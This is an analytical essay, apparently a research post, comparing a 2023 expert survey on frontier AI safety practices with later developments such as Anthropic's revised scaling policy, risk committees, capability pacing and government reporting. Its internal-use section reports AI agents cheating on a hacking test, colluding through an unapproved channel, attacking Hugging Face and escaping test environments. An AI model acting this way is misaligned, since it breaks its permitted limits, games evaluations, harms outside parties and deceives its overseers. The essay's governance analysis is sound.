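Pausing when a model shows "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" scored 1.6 in the 2023 survey. A few months later, Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not include this commitment.

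The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though the policy no longer requires it to.

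When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
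- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

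Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a press statement that Firstpost quotes. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research, and leave the lead to less responsible developers. Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

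An episode two weeks before the rewrite shows how this could happen. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. There is no evidence that Anthropic slanted its answer, but a company making such a close call has a strong interest in one of the outcomes.

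The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second broadened this exception. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

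Williams and Freund write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the 2023 survey, but the views are their own. They were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive, mainly because they value the new reports and prefer honesty to a promise that a company will not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the pause commitment was never strong evidence that the 2023 consensus had changed what a developer would do.

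The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. But Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. This support depends on well-resourced rivals in several countries stopping together on terms everyone can verify.

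The companies, then, rejected pausing unilaterally. The 2023 statement that "AGI labs should pause" did not specify whether each lab should do so regardless of the others. Respondents could strongly agree whether they pictured the whole industry stopping together or a single company stopping while its rivals carried on.

### Risk committees and risk officers

A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each scored 1.4. In 2023, the researchers found neither at any developer. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found in the five published frameworks.

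| Developer | Who manages risk | Who oversees them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, but the chief executive has the final say | The board and a separate trust see risk reports; it is unclear whether they can veto a decision |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group, whose advice leadership can reject | A board committee on safety and security, which can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer named | No board-level committee named |
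| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, who approves releases, and a Director of Alignment and Risk | The board, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Owners for individual risks, but no body in overall charge | Nobody named |

OpenAI's committee is close to what respondents endorsed, and Anthropic's officer is the closest to a chief risk officer, with responsibilities built around one policy. Other companies have adopted these practices only partially or not at all. The other four companies in the index have not published a framework. Some practices may only appear to be missing, since a company can have a committee that its framework does not mention.

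Regulation may lead developers to adopt these structures where expert agreement did not. Under the EU's code of practice, as the institute summarises it, signatories should name a board-level committee or independent body to oversee severe risks, at least one member of management to support and monitor the company's handling of them, and someone such as a head of internal audit to check the process. These are nearly the same structures that Schuett and colleagues urged developers to consider in 2023. The survey may have influenced the code, but the drafters could also have taken the structures from banks and other older industries, which have long used them.

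### Internal use of models

One of the lowest-rated practices in 2023 was treating internal deployments like external ones, particularly by assessing the risks before staff start using a model (1.0). Most respondents agreed with it, but only mildly.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by the safety groups METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

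Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation, asking the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Other companies had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers.

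A risk assessment done just before public release comes too late to prevent harm like this. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire show that it completed the outside safety tests of its flagship model only after many of its own teams were using it. OpenAI also wrote that internal deployment becomes a meaningful source of risk once models are very good at hacking, and described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. It had therefore identified the general danger before the July attack, but still missed the attack.

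The case is not a clear-cut test of the ranking, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation, whereas the 2023 statement gave writing code as its example of internal use. Dangerous capability evaluations were the second most popular practice in the survey, and here the harm occurred during an evaluation. The most relevant practice may be containing dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from outside networks. That practice scored 1.3. Monitoring would also have helped, and respondents ranked it near the top, although the statement they rated was about systems already deployed.

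Still, the low score for internal use now looks mistaken, or at least out of date. Several later documents treat internal use as a separate risk. The three American state laws require a framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Anthropic's new risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

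### Jumps in capability

The statement that developers should not release models "much more capable than any existing models" scored only 0.6. Developers' staff agreed with it slightly more than other respondents (0.9 against 0.4), but Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing,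 and opposed a general pause.

The speed of progress had therefore become a central question, which the ranking gave little reason to expect. But these proposals differ from the statement that respondents had rated so low, which was about each company limiting what it released to the public. The letter is about the pace of development, and Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company does with a new model internally. In effect, the waiting period combines two of the least popular practices of 2023, avoiding jumps in capability and treating internal use like a release, and makes them binding on everyone. An expert who opposed the 2023 statement could support the new proposal without contradiction.

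The letter is also weak evidence that experts in general have changed their views, because it lists only people who chose to sign, not those who read it and disagreed. A survey of all the employees might find that most support pacing, or that only a committed minority does.

Developers have sometimes held back models that were a large jump in capability, even though no rule required it. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies judged some models in the first half of 2026 too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly all major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic later released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds.

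### Telling governments

That order also makes the low score for notifying a government before releasing a powerful model look odd. The practice scored 0.9 in 2023, but three years later a government was prepared to stop a release within days.

Developers now have several duties to report to governments. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU's code obliges signatories to send the AI Office a report documenting and justifying the safety of each model it covers. Anthropic has written procedures for reporting serious incidents under both regimes. OpenAI also gave the American and British institutes early versions of GPT-5.5 to test, which in effect told both governments that the model was coming.

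These duties only partly contradict the ranking. Much of what developers must report concerns incidents and assessed risks, and reporting safety incidents was among the most popular practices in 2023. Advance notice of every powerful release remains less common. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying any outside body when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims" to share information with governments in such a case.

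Reporting duties are also far from universal. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Why agreement and events diverged

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the retreat from pausing. Anthropic gave it as a reason, four competing companies weakened their pledges, and at least three of them or their leaders say they would accept a pause if their rivals did too. The companies' word alone would not be enough, because they have an interest in blaming rivals for a decision that also suits them commercially. But participants in the 2023 workshop predicted this problem before any company had a framework, and the workshop notes were a better guide to what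 happened to pausing than the scores were.

Whether developers adopt a safety practice seems to depend less on its cost than on whether it can take decisions out of executives' hands. Cost may account for Anthropic's reluctance to promise the strictest security, since the company found its current safeguards affordable and the next ones possibly out of reach. But most developers still do not describe a risk committee, which costs very little compared with a pause. Committees and pauses can both take a decision away from executives, while outside testers mostly provide information and leave the decision where it was. OpenAI's board committee is an exception to this pattern, and a handful of practices is too few to establish a rule.

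The audit statement looked like a success partly because its wording was vague. Vague wording also obscured the question of whether a company should pause alone. More precise wording would not have solved the problem of measuring capabilities. Anthropic wrote much more detailed thresholds than the survey's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and still could not tell whether its models had crossed them.

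For internal use, the most likely explanation is that the technology changed. Anthropic writes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it drafted its first policy in September 2023, but that they now run code, use computers and take many steps on their own. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that a model was much less dangerous when staff used it to help write code than when millions of strangers used it. The survey set no dates, so some respondents may also have expected the practice to matter only several years later.

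This suggests that some of the survey's findings become outdated faster than others. The main reason for having outsiders check a developer's work is the developer's conflict of interest, which remains. Concern about internal use depends on what the models can do, which changes every few months. A grader can still cite the 2023 survey on outside checks, but has good reason to look for newer evidence on internal use.

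Internal use, jumps in capability and notice to governments are not a fair basis for judging the whole ranking. They stand out because they became important later, and among 50 practices a few will always look underrated in hindsight. A proper test would trace all 50, including the many popular ones, such as capability evaluations and incident reporting, that have become more prominent as expected.

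The least certain explanation is that experts changed their minds. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 survey, and the later surveys had different respondents and questions. Companies could have backed away from pausing without their staff changing their minds, since staff were already less keen on it than other respondents in 2023.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, was one of the named respondents in 2023, but the answers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare Karnofsky's answers with the new policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the rewrite, argues that people should judge changes to such policies on their merits. It says the writer would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if future changes had been viewed differently. The writer seems more likely to have always expected to revise the commitment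 than to have turned against pausing.

Even a repeat of the survey would need care. Karnofsky, for example, was listed under Open Philanthropy, a foundation, in 2023 but would now count among developers' staff. If enough people have made similar moves, the average for each sector could shift even if nobody changed their mind.
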